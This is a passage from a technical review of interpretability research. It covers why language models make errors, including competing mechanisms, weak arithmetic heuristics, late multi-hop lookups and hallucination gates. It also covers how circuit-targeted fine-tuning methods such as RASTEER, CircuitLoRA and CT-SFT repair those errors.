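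To find out why, Rai and colleagues multiplied each component's output by the model's final matrix (the logit lens) and checked which of the four tokens scored highest. One attention head in CodeLlama gave the right token the highest score almost every time on all four versions of the task, better than the full model's average of 96%. Of the other 1,023 heads, six were at least 70% accurate on two versions and 27 on only one.

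A head that is accurate on only one version may not be counting brackets. Each version always has the same right answer, so a head that promotes the two-bracket token on every prompt will be perfect on one version and wrong on the other three. Many of the components that helped promoted one or more wrong tokens along with the right one, and none reliably promoted a token only when it was the answer. Rai and colleagues conclude that the models have sound mechanisms for this task but make errors when unreliable components outweigh them.

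The RASTEER method ranks a model's components by reliability and multiplies the outputs of the most reliable ones by a factor between 1.1 and 2. With ten attention heads strengthened this way, GPT-2 XL's accuracy rose from 0% to about 100% on both three and four brackets. With 60 heads strengthened, every model reached about 100% on every version of the task, except GPT-2 small on four brackets. This exception remains unexplained, since GPT-2 small has as many heads that are accurate on four brackets as GPT-2 medium, which did reach about 100%. Strengthening MLP neurons instead of heads barely improved accuracy, especially in the smaller models.

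The change did not damage the models' general coding ability. On HumanEval, a standard set of 164 programming problems, strengthening 20 heads changed CodeLlama's score from 30.5% to 29.9% and Pythia-6.9B's from 10.4% to 11.0%, a difference of one problem each. Llama 2 7B's score rose from 11.6% to 17.1%.

These effects are large, but the prompts all follow one template and differ mainly in the number to be printed. Rai and colleagues acknowledge that synthetic data may have exaggerated the method's success. When they tried it on arithmetic problems with two numbers, the gains were smaller and uneven. Pythia-6.9B improved from 14% to 35% on multiplication, and Llama 3 8B improved by 0.1 to 6 points depending on the operation. GPT-2 XL stayed at 0% on addition and subtraction, perhaps because it has no sound mechanism for these operations that the method could strengthen.

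### Why a correction does not identify the fault

Suppose that the right and wrong tokens start with equal logits. Components that work correctly then add 3 to the right token's logit, and faulty ones add 4 to the wrong token's. The wrong token's logit is now 1 higher, so the model would give that token a probability of 73% if these were the only two options.

| Intervention | Right token | Wrong token | Probability of the right token |
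| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3 | 4 | 27% |
| Double the sound components | 6 | 4 | 88% |
| Silence the faulty components | 3 | 0 | 95% |

Both interventions correct the answer. Doubling the reliable components would also have worked if no component were faulty and the 4 came from ordinary components that are usually useful. RASTEER strengthens only reliable components, so its success shows that the model had a usable mechanism for closing brackets. It is weaker evidence that the other components were at fault. *Constructive Circuit Amplification* (Prakash, Ren and colleagues, 2025) cites the idea of competing mechanisms as a premise of its repair method, which also looks for components whose doubled output favours the right answer.

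The example assumes that contributions add up and that components do not affect one another, neither of which is guaranteed in a transformer. In GPT-2 medium, strengthening ten well-chosen heads gave about 100% accuracy on four brackets. When Rai and colleagues also strengthened five heads that a circuit search had found at earlier token positions, accuracy fell to 4%. The search ranked those heads as important to the task, but they pass information to other components instead of directly raising the answer's logit. Doubling such a signal can push the later components outside the range in which they work properly.

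A model may also have more than one set of components that can be strengthened to correct the same errors. In Pythia-6.9B, Rai and colleagues found two non-overlapping sets of four attention heads, and strengthening either set alone corrected nearly all the errors. A researcher who had found only one set might have concluded that the errors could be corrected only by strengthening those heads.

### When the competing mechanism is also useful

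A component that causes an error on one prompt may help produce the correct answer on another. In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-2 small on prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model can recall "Apple" from training or copy "Google" from the prompt. It ranked the copied word above the recalled one on 96% of 10,000 prompts about facts that it normally got right.

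Ortu and colleagues traced the two words through the model with the logit lens. The logit of the copied word, "Google", began to clearly exceed that of "Apple" after the fifth of the 12 layers, mainly because of the attention blocks. The most active heads all attended to "Google", whichever word they favoured. Those that favoured "Apple" did so mostly by lowering the logit of "Google" rather than raising that of "Apple". The researchers could substantially strengthen the factual answer by increasing a few attention weights.

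Whether "Google" is an error depends on what the user wants. Copying is reasonable here because the prompt includes the word "redefine", but it would be harmful if the user were only quoting a false claim. Permanently weakening the heads that copy would therefore reduce errors in the second case but cause them in the first. A repair would have to change when those heads copy.

It is also unclear how far the details carry over to newer models. Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, reproduced the main results on GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B, but found that attention heads were much less specialised in Llama 3.1 8B. If many heads each contribute a little to both answers, it will be harder to isolate a small set of faulty components.

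Behavioural evidence suggests that interference is not limited to old models. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) tested 54 models on prompts that give several successive values for the same item, and analysed over 15,000 wrong answers. Values that appeared nowhere in the prompt accounted for 0.9% of errors when later values interfered with an earlier one, and 0.2% when earlier values interfered with a later one. This low rate of invented values is consistent with a failure to select among competing candidates. But the study did not look inside the models, so it does not show whether particular components made the wrong selection.

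### Rules that favour the right answer too weakly

Nikankin and colleagues' work on arithmetic suggests how a model can fail without any faulty component. They studied prompts such as "226 − 68 =" in Llama 3 8B and three other models. A few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, where the MLP blocks in the second half of the model produce the answer. For each operation, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough to reproduce most of the model's performance.

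Most of these neurons follow simple rules. One neuron in layer 24 is most active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of the numbers in that range. Others respond to even numbers or to an operand within a certain range. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the most important neurons to at least one such rule, and call the collection a "bag of heuristics".

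A rule of this kind always favours wrong answers along with the right one. Suppose, to simplify, that one neuron raises the score of every number from 150 to 180, another raises every number ending in 8, and a third raises a group that contains 158 but not 168 or 178. Together they make 158 the top answer. If the third neuron stays inactive, the first two still work correctly, but they raise 158, 168 and 178 equally, so a small contribution from anywhere else in the model will decide between them.

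Silencing all the neurons for one rule reduced accuracy on the prompts where that rule applied by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. The model still answered most of these prompts correctly, partly because each sum relies on several rules and partly because neurons often fail to fire on sums that fit their rule.

Nikankin and colleagues then compared 50 sums that Llama 3 8B got right with 50 that it got wrong. The wrong ones had slightly more neurons whose rules should apply, but these neurons added a little less in total to the right answer's logit. The mechanism is therefore incomplete in that the neurons do not fire strongly enough on the failed sums or do not favour the right number enough.

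The evidence for this is modest, because the difference was slight and the comparison used only 100 sums. The comparison also measured support for the right answer but not for the wrong answer the model gave. In the example with 3 and 4, this would mean measuring the 3 but not the 4. The result therefore does not rule out a contribution from faulty components.

Nikankin and colleagues doubt that adjusting activations after training can improve arithmetic much, and suggest that improvement may require changes to training or architecture. RASTEER's small gains in Llama 3 8B are consistent with that view, but its larger gains in Pythia-6.9B show that adjusting activations can correct some errors. However, RASTEER strengthened only attention heads, and Nikankin and colleagues found that the answer to a sum is produced mainly by MLP neurons. They also studied only models that treat a number of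 up to three digits as one token, and a model that processes each digit separately might do arithmetic differently.

### A step that comes too late

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so a later step in a computation may not have enough layers left. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Hopping Too Late* with questions that require two facts, such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The model first has to work out that the performer is John Lennon, then recall that his spouse was Yoko Ono. They built 82,020 such questions and, for each of six models, selected one group that the model answered correctly and another where it knew each fact when asked separately but failed to combine them. Missing knowledge therefore could not explain the errors in the second group.

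A method called Patchscopes showed when each name appeared. It inserts a vector from one run into a separate prompt that asks the model to describe an entity, and the description shows what the vector encodes. The vector at the word "Imagine" typically encoded John Lennon in the early layers, and the vector at the last word typically encoded Yoko Ono in the middle and upper layers. This suggests that the model looks up the two facts one after the other. If it identifies Lennon late, the remaining layers may not contain the information about his wife, even if earlier layers do.

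The timing data only partly support this. In four of the six models, Lennon's counterpart appeared later in failed questions than in successful ones, by an average of 0.2 to 3 layers. In the other two, it appeared slightly earlier. Stronger evidence comes from back-patching, which copies a vector from a later layer into an earlier layer at the same position and runs the model from there, so that the vector passes through the layers in between again. For up to 66% of the failed questions, at least one choice of layers produced the right answer.

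That figure is an upper limit, because it counts a question as correctable if any choice of layers works. A model with 32 layers has nearly 500 pairs of a later and an earlier layer, and nobody would know in advance which pair to use. The high figure still shows that the model often had the necessary knowledge and could use it when the intermediate result was available at an earlier layer.

Timing is unlikely to explain all of these failures. In 33% to 65% of them, depending on the model, Patchscopes found the right final answer encoded at the last word, but the model wrote something else. The test is lenient because it counts the answer as present if the name appears in any of three sampled descriptions. But if the answer was there, the second step had succeeded and something later outweighed its result, which is closer to the interference that Rai and colleagues describe.

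An error caused by timing has no faulty component to remove, because both lookups work. The layers that do the second lookup come too early to use the result of the first. Training could help by storing the second fact in later layers as well, or by making the first lookup happen sooner. Having the model write "John Lennon" before it continues should also help, because the name then enters the first layer as an ordinary token.

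### Answering without knowing and failing to check

Some errors occur when a model answers a question it should decline. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues describe features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that lead the model to say it cannot answer. These features are active by default, but features for familiar people and things suppress them. The model therefore answers when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declines when asked about an invented person. When the researchers activated the features for familiar names, the model named a sport for the invented person too.

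This gate can open at the wrong time. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a well-known one that he did not write. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that his name was familiar enough to suppress the model's default of declining to answer, even though it could not recall a suitable paper. Closing the gate would stop the false answer, but the model still couldn't name a paper he wrote. Researchers could therefore count this repair as a success if they measure honesty but a failure if they measure accuracy.

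*H-Neurons* (Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports that fewer than 0.1% of a model's neurons were enough to predict when it would hallucinate. Changing the activity of these neurons also changed how readily the model complied with requests it should have questioned. This suggests that some false answers arise from a general tendency to give the user an answer, rather than from a fault in recalling the particular fact.

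Bertolazzi and colleagues (2025), in *The Validation Gap*, studied why models fail to notice mistakes by looking for the circuits that detect arithmetic errors in four small models. The models relied heavily on attention heads that check whether numbers in a written solution match one another. They did this checking in the middle layers but computed the correct result mostly in higher layers, so they didn't yet have that result to compare the solution with. This explains why a model misses an error but not why it made the error, so repairing the check alone would help only if the model then corrected its work.

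### Predicting wrong steps from the graph

All these accounts depend on the model computing differently when it is wrong. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) tested this on written solutions in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*. They replaced the MLP blocks of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with transcoders and drew an attribution graph for each step of a solution. They summarised each graph in numbers, such as how many features were active, how strongly they influenced the output and how densely they were connected. They trained a standard classifier on these numbers to predict whether the step was wrong.

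The steps came from logical expressions, arithmetic expressions and GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. Zhao and colleagues discarded every step after the first wrong one in a solution, because it is unclear how to judge a correct calculation that uses a wrong number. The table gives the AUROC, which is the chance that the classifier ranks a random wrong step as more suspicious than a random correct one (50% for guessing).

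| Training data | Logic | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logic | 75.9% | 69.6% | 44.4% |
| Arithmetic | 61.6% | 92.5% | 57.0% |
| GSM8K | 45.8% | 55.1% | 70.2% |
| All three | 65.2% | 90.5% | 70.6% |
| Best rival method | 58.8% | 76.5% | 62.6% |

When Zhao and colleagues trained and tested the classifier on the same kind of problem, it beat every method they compared it with. It transferred moderately well between logic and arithmetic, but barely or not at all between GSM8K and either of them. This counts against the idea that all wrong reasoning produces the same pattern in the graph. Part of the difference may come from writing style, since GSM8K solutions use ordinary sentences and the others use symbolic steps.

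Even in the best result, the classifier raised too many false alarms to be reliable. To catch 95% of the wrong arithmetic steps, it also had to flag 37% of the correct ones. Only 1.2% of the steps were wrong, so about 97% of its warnings would be false. On GSM8K, it had to flag 80% of the correct steps. Another language model labelled the GSM8K steps, and when the researchers checked its judgements on logic and arithmetic, these showed only fair agreement with people's judgements after allowing for chance.

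A more basic problem is that the main experiment drew each graph at the last token of a step, when the mistake was already in the text. The graph could therefore show how the model reacts to a wrong number instead of how it produced one. When Zhao and colleagues drew the graph before the step began, the AUROC fell from 92.5% to 86.0% on arithmetic and from 75.9% to 68.7% on logic, and stayed at about 70% on GSM8K. Much of the signal was present before the model wrote the mistake, which is better evidence that it relates to the cause. It could still reflect how hard the next step was.

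Zhao and colleagues then corrected two errors by changing single features. In the first, the model had to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). It correctly found 5 + 9 = 14 but multiplied 14 by 7 before adding the other 7, and got 105. The graph showed an unusually active feature for multiplication in the last layer. When the researchers set that feature to zero, the model added first and got the right answer, 147. In the second, the model had to evaluate −(5 + 4 × 9). It found 41 but subtracted it from −1, which gave −42. When the researchers strengthened a feature for multiplication, the model multiplied 41 by −1 and got −41.

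These cases show that a single feature can determine what the model does next, but not that the feature was the source of the mistake. The feature in the first case was in the last layer, which is followed only by the conversion to logits, so at each token it could affect only which token the model wrote. Silencing it probably made "Multiply" less likely at the start of the step, and once the model had written "Add" instead, the rest of the step followed from that. Whatever made the model prefer to multiply too early happened earlier in the computation. Both cases involved features for multiplication, one too active and the other not active enough, so neither feature was wrong in general. Zhao and colleagues call the result a proof of concept, not a general solution.

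### Errors with no faulty part

Some errors may not come from a faulty circuit. A model that never learned a fact cannot recall it, no matter how researchers adjust its existing components. A model may also have learned something false from its training text, in which case its recall circuit would work exactly as it does for true facts and only the stored content would be wrong. Changing that content could correct the answer, but calling the recall circuit an error circuit would be misleading.

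Other errors may come from many small contributions. Each neuron that Nikankin and colleagues studied adds only a little to an answer, so a model can get a sum wrong because dozens of them contribute slightly too little. Shone and Dunlap's work suggests the same for facts. In such cases, a search that must return a small set of components will still return one, perhaps a set whose removal happens to change the answer. When two logits differ by only 1, removing any of many different sets could do this.

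In Biran and colleagues' experiment, the models had learned both facts needed for the answer but still failed, so missing knowledge cannot explain those errors. In Rai and colleagues' experiment, adjusting ten attention heads was enough for GPT-2 XL to go from never closing four brackets correctly to almost always doing so. Small, targeted changes can correct some errors, though the evidence is strongest for short, uniform tasks.

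### Telling the accounts apart

The most useful measurement would compare failed prompts with similar ones that the model gets right. Suppose that on the failed prompts, components that work correctly add 3 to the right token's score and other components add 4 to the wrong token's score. If the right token gets 5 and the wrong one gets 4 on successful prompts, the failures come from weaker support for the right answer. If they get 3 and 2, the failures come from stronger support for the wrong answer. Someone who studies only the failures can't distinguish these two cases. The model should also respond differently to intervention in each case.

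| Account | What should correct the error | What should make little difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Faulty components outweigh sound ones | silencing the faulty ones, or strengthening the sound ones | silencing random components of similar strength |
| Support for the right answer is too weak | strengthening that support | replacing the support for the wrong answer with its value from successful prompts |
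| A step comes too late | moving the intermediate result to an earlier layer | strengthening the last step where it is |
| A gate opens wrongly | closing it, which gives a refusal instead of a false answer | strengthening the recall of a fact the model lacks |
| The model does not check its work | giving the check access to the finished result | changing the check when the model has no chance to revise |
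| The mechanism is absent | training a new one | strengthening or silencing any existing components |

Errors are hardest to attribute to a missing mechanism, because a search may fail only because the method was poor. If strengthening the top-ranked heads leaves accuracy at 0%, strengthening different heads might still work. Conversely, a very flexible search may find a combination of heads that gives the right answers by accident. Testing any correction on new prompts that require different answers helps detect such accidents, because a combination that merely favours certain tokens should then fail.

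Real collections of errors are also likely to have different causes. A model may fail one word problem because it copied the wrong number from the question, another because it multiplied too early, and a third because it never learned the method. A circuit found from all three failures together could improve the average score without explaining any one of them.

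## What fine-tuning changes, and training confined to a circuit

Retraining a small circuit is a promising way to repair an error if fine-tuning mostly strengthens mechanisms the model already has. The right mechanism may then need only a small adjustment to a few components. If training has to build a new mechanism, nobody can say in advance which components it will use.

### The same heads before and after training

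*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) tested this premise on entity tracking, a task much like entity binding. Each prompt lists the contents of seven boxes and ends with, for example, "Box F contains the". Llama-7B named the right object 66% of the time. Two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic reached 82%, although their fine-tuning data did not involve boxes.

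Prakash and colleagues used path patching to find a circuit of 72 of the 1,024 attention heads in the original Llama-7B. The heads form a chain of four groups that passes along the object's position in the prompt. The first group gathers this information where the prompt originally mentions the box, the second picks it up where the question names the box, and the third carries it to the last token. The fourth uses it to attend to the object and raise that object's logit.

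They then kept the same 72 heads in each fine-tuned model and replaced every other head's output with its average.

| Model | Fine-tuned on | Full model | The 72 heads alone | Faithfulness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-7B | nothing | 66% | 66% | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | conversations | 67% | 65% | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | arithmetic, with LoRA | 82% | 73% | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% | 0.88 |

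Random sets of heads of the same size scored 0% or 1%, so the old circuit clearly still accounts for most of the models' performance. Arithmetic training added 16 percentage points, but the circuit's 72 heads reproduce only six or seven of them, and even those may come partly from the MLP blocks, which the experiment left running. When Prakash and colleagues ran a new circuit search on the two arithmetic models, they found circuits of 175 heads that contained roughly the original 72.

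Patching between models gives better evidence that fine-tuning strengthens an existing circuit. Prakash and colleagues copied the outputs of circuit components from a fine-tuned model into the original Llama-7B, and the original model got better at the task. That would be unlikely if fine-tuning had introduced a new way of encoding the information. They attribute most of the gain to heads that handle positions more accurately, and the same heads had the same roles in all four models.

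### A thin layer over an old ability

In a commercial model, nobody knows exactly which abilities were there before fine-tuning. So in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023), Jain, Kirk and colleagues used small transformers with known abilities. They compiled some from programs and trained others on strings from an artificial grammar. They count a model as having an ability if a simple linear readout can recover the right result at some layer, even when the model's final answer does not show it.

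If $f$ is an ability from the original training, they found that fine-tuning usually left $f$ alone and learned a small addition $g$, so that the model computed

$$g(f(x)).$$

They call $g$ a wrapper. In one task, a model that can count the letter a has to learn to count the letter b. If every string in the fine-tuning data has one more b than a, the model can get every answer right by counting the a's and adding 1. A model that does this will answer 3 instead of 5 on a new string with two a's and five b's.

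Wrappers were often confined to a few weights or neurons. When Jain and colleagues pruned these, the model went back to its old task and could no longer do the new one. Abilities that seemed to have vanished during fine-tuning came back after a little training on the original kind of data. The researchers found supporting evidence in language models trained on simple children's stories. However, most of their work used artificial tasks, and they expect abilities in real models to be less clear-cut.

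These results are encouraging for small repairs, since a small change can redirect an existing ability. But the counting example also shows how a repair can go wrong. If a repair set contains only word problems on which the model's answer was one too low, training may teach the model to add 1. Its score on similar problems would rise without any improvement in how it solves them. Testing the model on new problems that the original model got right, or got wrong by some other amount, would reveal this.

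### Tasks the model starts out failing

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, object that earlier studies chose tasks the models could already do before fine-tuning. Llama-7B was already far above chance at entity tracking, and GPT-2 could already do well on the indirect-object task that Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili studied. On such tasks, fine-tuning can do little more than add a few components to a circuit that already works.

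Wang and colleagues picked five kinds of math problem that Pythia-1.4B mostly got wrong: addition and subtraction, multiplication and division, number sequences, least common multiples, and linear functions. Its accuracy on them ranged from 16% to 40%. They fine-tuned the model with LoRA, saved ten checkpoints during training, and used EAP-IG to find a circuit containing 5% of the model's edges at each checkpoint.

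The circuits kept most of their nodes, but their edges changed two to three times as much as their nodes did, as a percentage of the number at the start. Most of the added and deleted edges were in the middle layers, while the early layers barely changed. The changes became smaller as training went on and accuracy levelled off. Wang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning reorganises connections into a new circuit, whereas earlier work had described it as adding components to an old one.

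The disagreement with Prakash and colleagues is smaller than it looks. They also found that the old attention heads stayed in use, but they did not compare individual edges, so the connections between their 72 heads may have changed as well. Edges can also change more easily than nodes, because a node remains in the circuit as long as one of its edges does. A head can therefore swap most of its connections and still count as unchanged.

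Some of the edge changes may also come from the circuit search. Méloux and colleagues showed that circuits found in one fixed model vary a lot with the choice of prompts, so two checkpoints could appear to differ even if training had changed nothing important. Wang and colleagues checked that their circuits were more stable under altered prompts than circuits from a randomly initialised model, which rules out pure noise. A better baseline would be the number of edges that change when someone repeats the search on the same checkpoint.

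The circuit found before fine-tuning is also hard to interpret. At that point the model got only 18% of sums and differences right, so a faithful circuit would reproduce mostly wrong answers. If that circuit shares its nodes with the later one, the model probably used the same heads and MLP blocks to attempt the problem before it could solve it. The overlap would not show that the model already had the right mechanism.

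### Giving more capacity to the layers that change

Wang and colleagues used their finding to improve LoRA. The rank of a LoRA correction is the width of its thin matrices, and a higher rank allows a more complicated change. Their method, CircuitLoRA, works as follows:

1. Find a circuit before fine-tuning and another one after it.
2. Add up the changes in edge scores for each layer, and pick the five layers with the largest totals.
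3. Go back to the original model and train it again, with a high rank in those five layers and a lower rank everywhere else.

As a control, they gave the high rank to five random layers. The table shows accuracy after training, averaged over five runs.

| Method | Weights trained | Sums and differences | Products and quotients | Sequences | Common multiples | Functions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
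| No fine-tuning | 0% | 18.3% | 39.8% | 15.7% | 18.8% | 32.0% |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 0.88% | 78.4% | 95.5% | 83.4% | 91.2% | 97.3% |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 1.75% | 80.5% | 96.3% | 92.7% | 92.8% | 98.6% |
| Random layers, ranks 8 and 32 | 0.72% | 77.5% | 95.5% | 81.7% | 90.4% | 97.7% |
| CircuitLoRA, ranks 8 and 32 | 0.72% | 82.7% | 96.0% | 92.2% | 92.6% | 99.4% |

CircuitLoRA did about as well as ordinary LoRA that trained more than twice as many weights. It beat the random layers by an average of 4.0 points, though half of that came from the sequences. The average advantage fell to 2.0 points with ranks of 32 and 64.

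The random control makes this good evidence that the choice of layers matters, but it doesn't show that a circuit is needed to find them. The edges changed most in the middle layers, so simply giving those layers a higher rank might work just as well. CircuitLoRA also requires fine-tuning the model once to identify which layers to favour. It helps divide the trainable parameters among the layers, but it still trains every layer, so its results don't show that the less favoured ones can stay frozen.

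Wang and colleagues also tried two-step problems such as (61 − 45) × 45, on which the original model scored 0.9%. They merged the circuits for the separate operations and used the merged circuit to choose layers. Accuracy was 65.5%, compared with 67.2% using a circuit for the two-step problems themselves and 62.3% using random layers. A circuit for a simple skill may therefore help somewhat in choosing layers for a harder task that uses that skill.

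### How few weights reinforcement learning changes

In reinforcement learning, a model usually writes its own answers, and training makes high-reward answers more likely. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared the weights of published models before and after this stage. They also included methods such as DPO (direct preference optimisation), which learns from pairs of better and worse answers.

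Mukherjee and colleagues found that reinforcement learning left between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights unchanged, even though it could alter all of them. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged. The difference appears to come from the data, since supervised training on a model's own good answers changed few weights, while DPO on unfamiliar answers changed many.

| Training | Answers close to what the model would write | Weights unchanged |
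| --- | --- | --- |
| Reinforcement learning, DeepSeek-R1-Zero | yes | 86.0% |
| DPO, Tulu 3 8B | yes | 81.4% |
| Supervised, on the model's own selected answers, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | yes | 91.2% |
| Supervised, Llama 3.1 8B | no | 6.8% |
| DPO, Llama 3.1 8B and Zephyr 7B | no | 6.8% and 7.7% |

If a model already assigns an answer a high probability, training can raise that probability by changing the model only slightly. This fits the premise that training on such data strengthens existing behaviour.

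To test whether the weights that had stayed the same in the first run mattered, Mukherjee and colleagues retrained the starting model on the same data with the gradients for those weights set to zero. With DPO, the restricted model averaged 41.9% on five tests, compared with 40.3% for the unrestricted one. With PRIME, a reinforcement learning method that also rewards intermediate steps, it scored 72.2% on 500 maths problems, compared with 69.8%. All the weights of the two models agreed to within 0.0001. As with CircuitLoRA, though, the researchers needed a full training run to find out which weights to train.

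The set of changed weights was partly reproducible. Two runs that differed only in their random seed shared about 60% of their changed weights, compared with 37% expected by chance. When the data and the algorithm also differed, the overlap was still more than twice the chance level.

Some of the sparsity may consist of many changes too small to record, because the models store their weights in bfloat16, a format with only two or three significant digits. Near 0.02, the numbers it can represent are about 0.00012 apart, so a weight of that size can move by almost 0.00006, or 0.3% of its value, and round back to where it started. Rounding would not explain why supervised training on unfamiliar answers changed so many more weights in the same format, so the difference between the two kinds of training is probably real. But it may lie more in how far the weights moved than in how many received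 any training signal.

### Why a sparse change need not mean a small mechanism

These percentages don't measure the size of a circuit, because the changed weights were spread almost evenly over the model, with a similar share in nearly every weight matrix of every layer. If 20% of the weights change and the changes are spread evenly, a row with 4,096 weights will have about 820 changed ones, so practically every row in the model computes something slightly different. The repair method RESCUE instead changes whole rows, but only a small share of them.

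The changes were also nearly full-rank, at over 99% of the maximum in the four models that Mukherjee and colleagues checked, so they affected almost every independent direction in which a matrix can act. Even a very sparse change can do this. If training alters only the diagonal of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, it changes just 0.02% of the entries but all 4,096 outputs. A rank-1 LoRA correction may alter all 16.8 million entries, but it responds to only one direction of the input and changes the output along only one direction. Counting changed weights would therefore wrongly suggest that the LoRA correction is the broader change.

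A change can also be small because it switches an existing mechanism on or off. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, has a gate that makes it decline questions about unfamiliar names. Adjusting the few weights that control a gate like this could alter the answers to thousands of questions. The components that recall those answers, which could be very numerous, would stay the same.

Even when a fault lies in a few components, ordinary training may change others too. Gradient descent updates any weight whose change would reduce the loss, including weights outside the faulty components that can compensate for the fault. To keep a repair within a circuit, researchers have to restrict which weights training can update.

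### Training only the selected components

Researchers tried very small repairs before it was common to use circuits for this purpose. MINT (Model Improvement via Neuron Targeting), a 2023 method for code-writing models, searched for neurons that could turn a wrong token into the right one, and usually changed only one or two of them. The method suits individual mistakes better than a general weakness because each correction targets a particular output.

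Circuit-tuning, which Li and colleagues proposed in 2025, covers a whole task. Nur'aini, Purwarianti and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms are Transferable*, describe it as a loop that prunes the model to a circuit using edge attribution patching, updates only that circuit's parameters, and then prunes again. Repeating the search makes sense if edges change during training, as Wang and colleagues found, because the initial circuit would soon be out of date. But the loop may change many more weights than any one circuit contains. If each circuit has 5% of the model's components, and half of those in each later circuit have not been trained before, ten rounds will train 27.5% of the components.

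Nur'aini and colleagues instead choose a set of attention heads once and use the same set throughout training. Their method, CT-SFT (circuit-targeted supervised fine-tuning), adapts a model to languages with little labelled text. They tested it on Qwen2.5-0.5B, mainly on classifying the sentiment of short texts from Indonesia. First they taught the model the task with 50 Indonesian examples. Then they looked for the heads that performed it and trained those heads on Acehnese, Buginese, Javanese or Minangkabau.

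CT-SFT needs no corrupted prompts, which are hard to write for ordinary text. Instead, it compares a head's output $a_s(x)$ with its average $\mu_s$ over a sample that contains each label equally often. The difference,

$$\beta_s = a_s(x) - \mu_s,$$

is what the head adds for this particular text. The method follows this difference through the network to the logits and scores the head by

$$R_s = \beta_s(y_c) - \frac{1}{|Y_{\text{other}}|}\sum_{y \in Y_{\text{other}}} \beta_s(y),$$

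where $y_c$ is the right label, $Y_{\text{other}}$ is the set of wrong ones, and $\beta_s(y)$ is the head's contribution to the logit of $y$. A head that adds 0.9 to the right label and 0.8 and 0.7 to the two wrong ones has a large effect but a score of only 0.15. One that adds 0.3 to the right label and takes 0.1 from each of the others scores 0.4, and is more use for telling the labels apart.

The search first selects the six heads that score highest at the output. It can then add six that feed those, and another six that feed the second group, for a circuit of 6, 12 or 18 heads. During training, CT-SFT sets the gradient to zero for every other head, all the MLP blocks and the token embeddings. It still trains the weights of the normalisation layers throughout the model. These weights are few, but they rescale the input to every head and MLP block, so training them also somewhat changes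 the computation outside the circuit.

### How much the choice of heads matters

Nur’aini and colleagues compared the circuit with an equal number of heads that scored closest to zero and so seemed almost irrelevant to the task. The accuracies below average their results over the four languages.

| Trained in the new language | 25 examples | 100 examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All weights | 37.5% | 46.7% |
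| 6 circuit heads | 49.7% | 53.6% |
| 6 near-zero heads | 49.2% | 51.3% |
| 12 circuit heads | 52.0% | 56.6% |
| 12 near-zero heads | 49.9% | 53.6% |
| 18 circuit heads | 51.0% | 56.6% |
| 18 near-zero heads | 50.4% | 56.8% |

With 25 examples, training any small set of heads beat training the whole model by about 12 points or more. Choosing the circuit's heads over others added at most about two more points. With 18 heads and 100 examples, the near-zero heads did slightly better on average than the circuit's heads, because of the results for Javanese and Minangkabau. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from training very little of the model, and only a small part from training the right heads.

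Full fine-tuning is also a weak baseline here. With 25 examples, it averaged 37.5%, not far above the 33% expected from guessing among three labels. It did badly even without a change of language. When Nur’aini and colleagues fully fine-tuned the Indonesian model on 25 more Indonesian examples, its accuracy fell from 75.7% to 70.6%. Training random heads gave better results, and training the circuit gave better and more consistent results still.

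The proposed explanation for the mixed results is the distance between languages. The Indonesian model was initially worse at Acehnese and Buginese, and training the circuit heads worked better for these two in most comparisons. On this account, the mechanism has to change for such languages, while for closer ones it may be better to leave it alone and adjust something else. A second task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, showed the same pattern after training on 250 English examples. Thai, the hardest of four new languages, gained most from training the circuit, while training the near-zero heads more often worked better for Vietnamese, Spanish and Chinese.

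This explanation is reasonable, but it came after the results, and many of the differences are only one or two points. Predicting the results for new languages would test it better. The second task showed more clearly that the method depends on an ability the model already has. After only 50 English examples, the model could not do the task reliably, and training selected heads was unstable and sometimes made the model worse.

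CT-SFT's most impressive result is how little the model forgot. Before the model learned another language, its accuracy on Indonesian was 75.7%. Full fine-tuning on one of the four languages reduced this to between 34% and 45%, while CT-SFT kept it between 75.6% and 77.1%. But for each CT-SFT figure, Nur’aini and colleagues report whichever of the two kinds of head did better. The figures are therefore good evidence that training a few heads protects what a model knows, but provide little evidence about whether those heads have to be the circuit.

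A repair method that corrects failed examples and leaves other answers intact may work because it trains the right components, or because it trains too few to do much damage. Comparing it with full fine-tuning cannot distinguish these explanations. Distinguishing them requires a comparison with training other components of the same number and kind. Near-zero heads are a more demanding comparison than random ones because a random set may include part of the circuit.

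### Compressing a behaviour after training

Lin, He and colleagues (2026), in *Crafting Reversible SFT Behaviors in Large Language Models*, work in the opposite order. They let fine-tuning change the whole model, then force the new behaviour into a small part of it. If $W_{\text{base}}$ is a weight matrix before fine-tuning and $\Delta W$ is the change, their model uses

$$W = W_{\text{base}} + M \odot \Delta W,$$

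where $M$ is a mask of zeros and ones. Wherever $M$ is 0, the weight returns to its original value. Each row and each column of the matrix has a gate, and a weight keeps its change only if both of its gates are open. The method trains the gates and the remaining changes together, closing as many gates as it can while the loss on the new behaviour stays below a fixed limit. Training the gates alone achieved less than half the sparsity.

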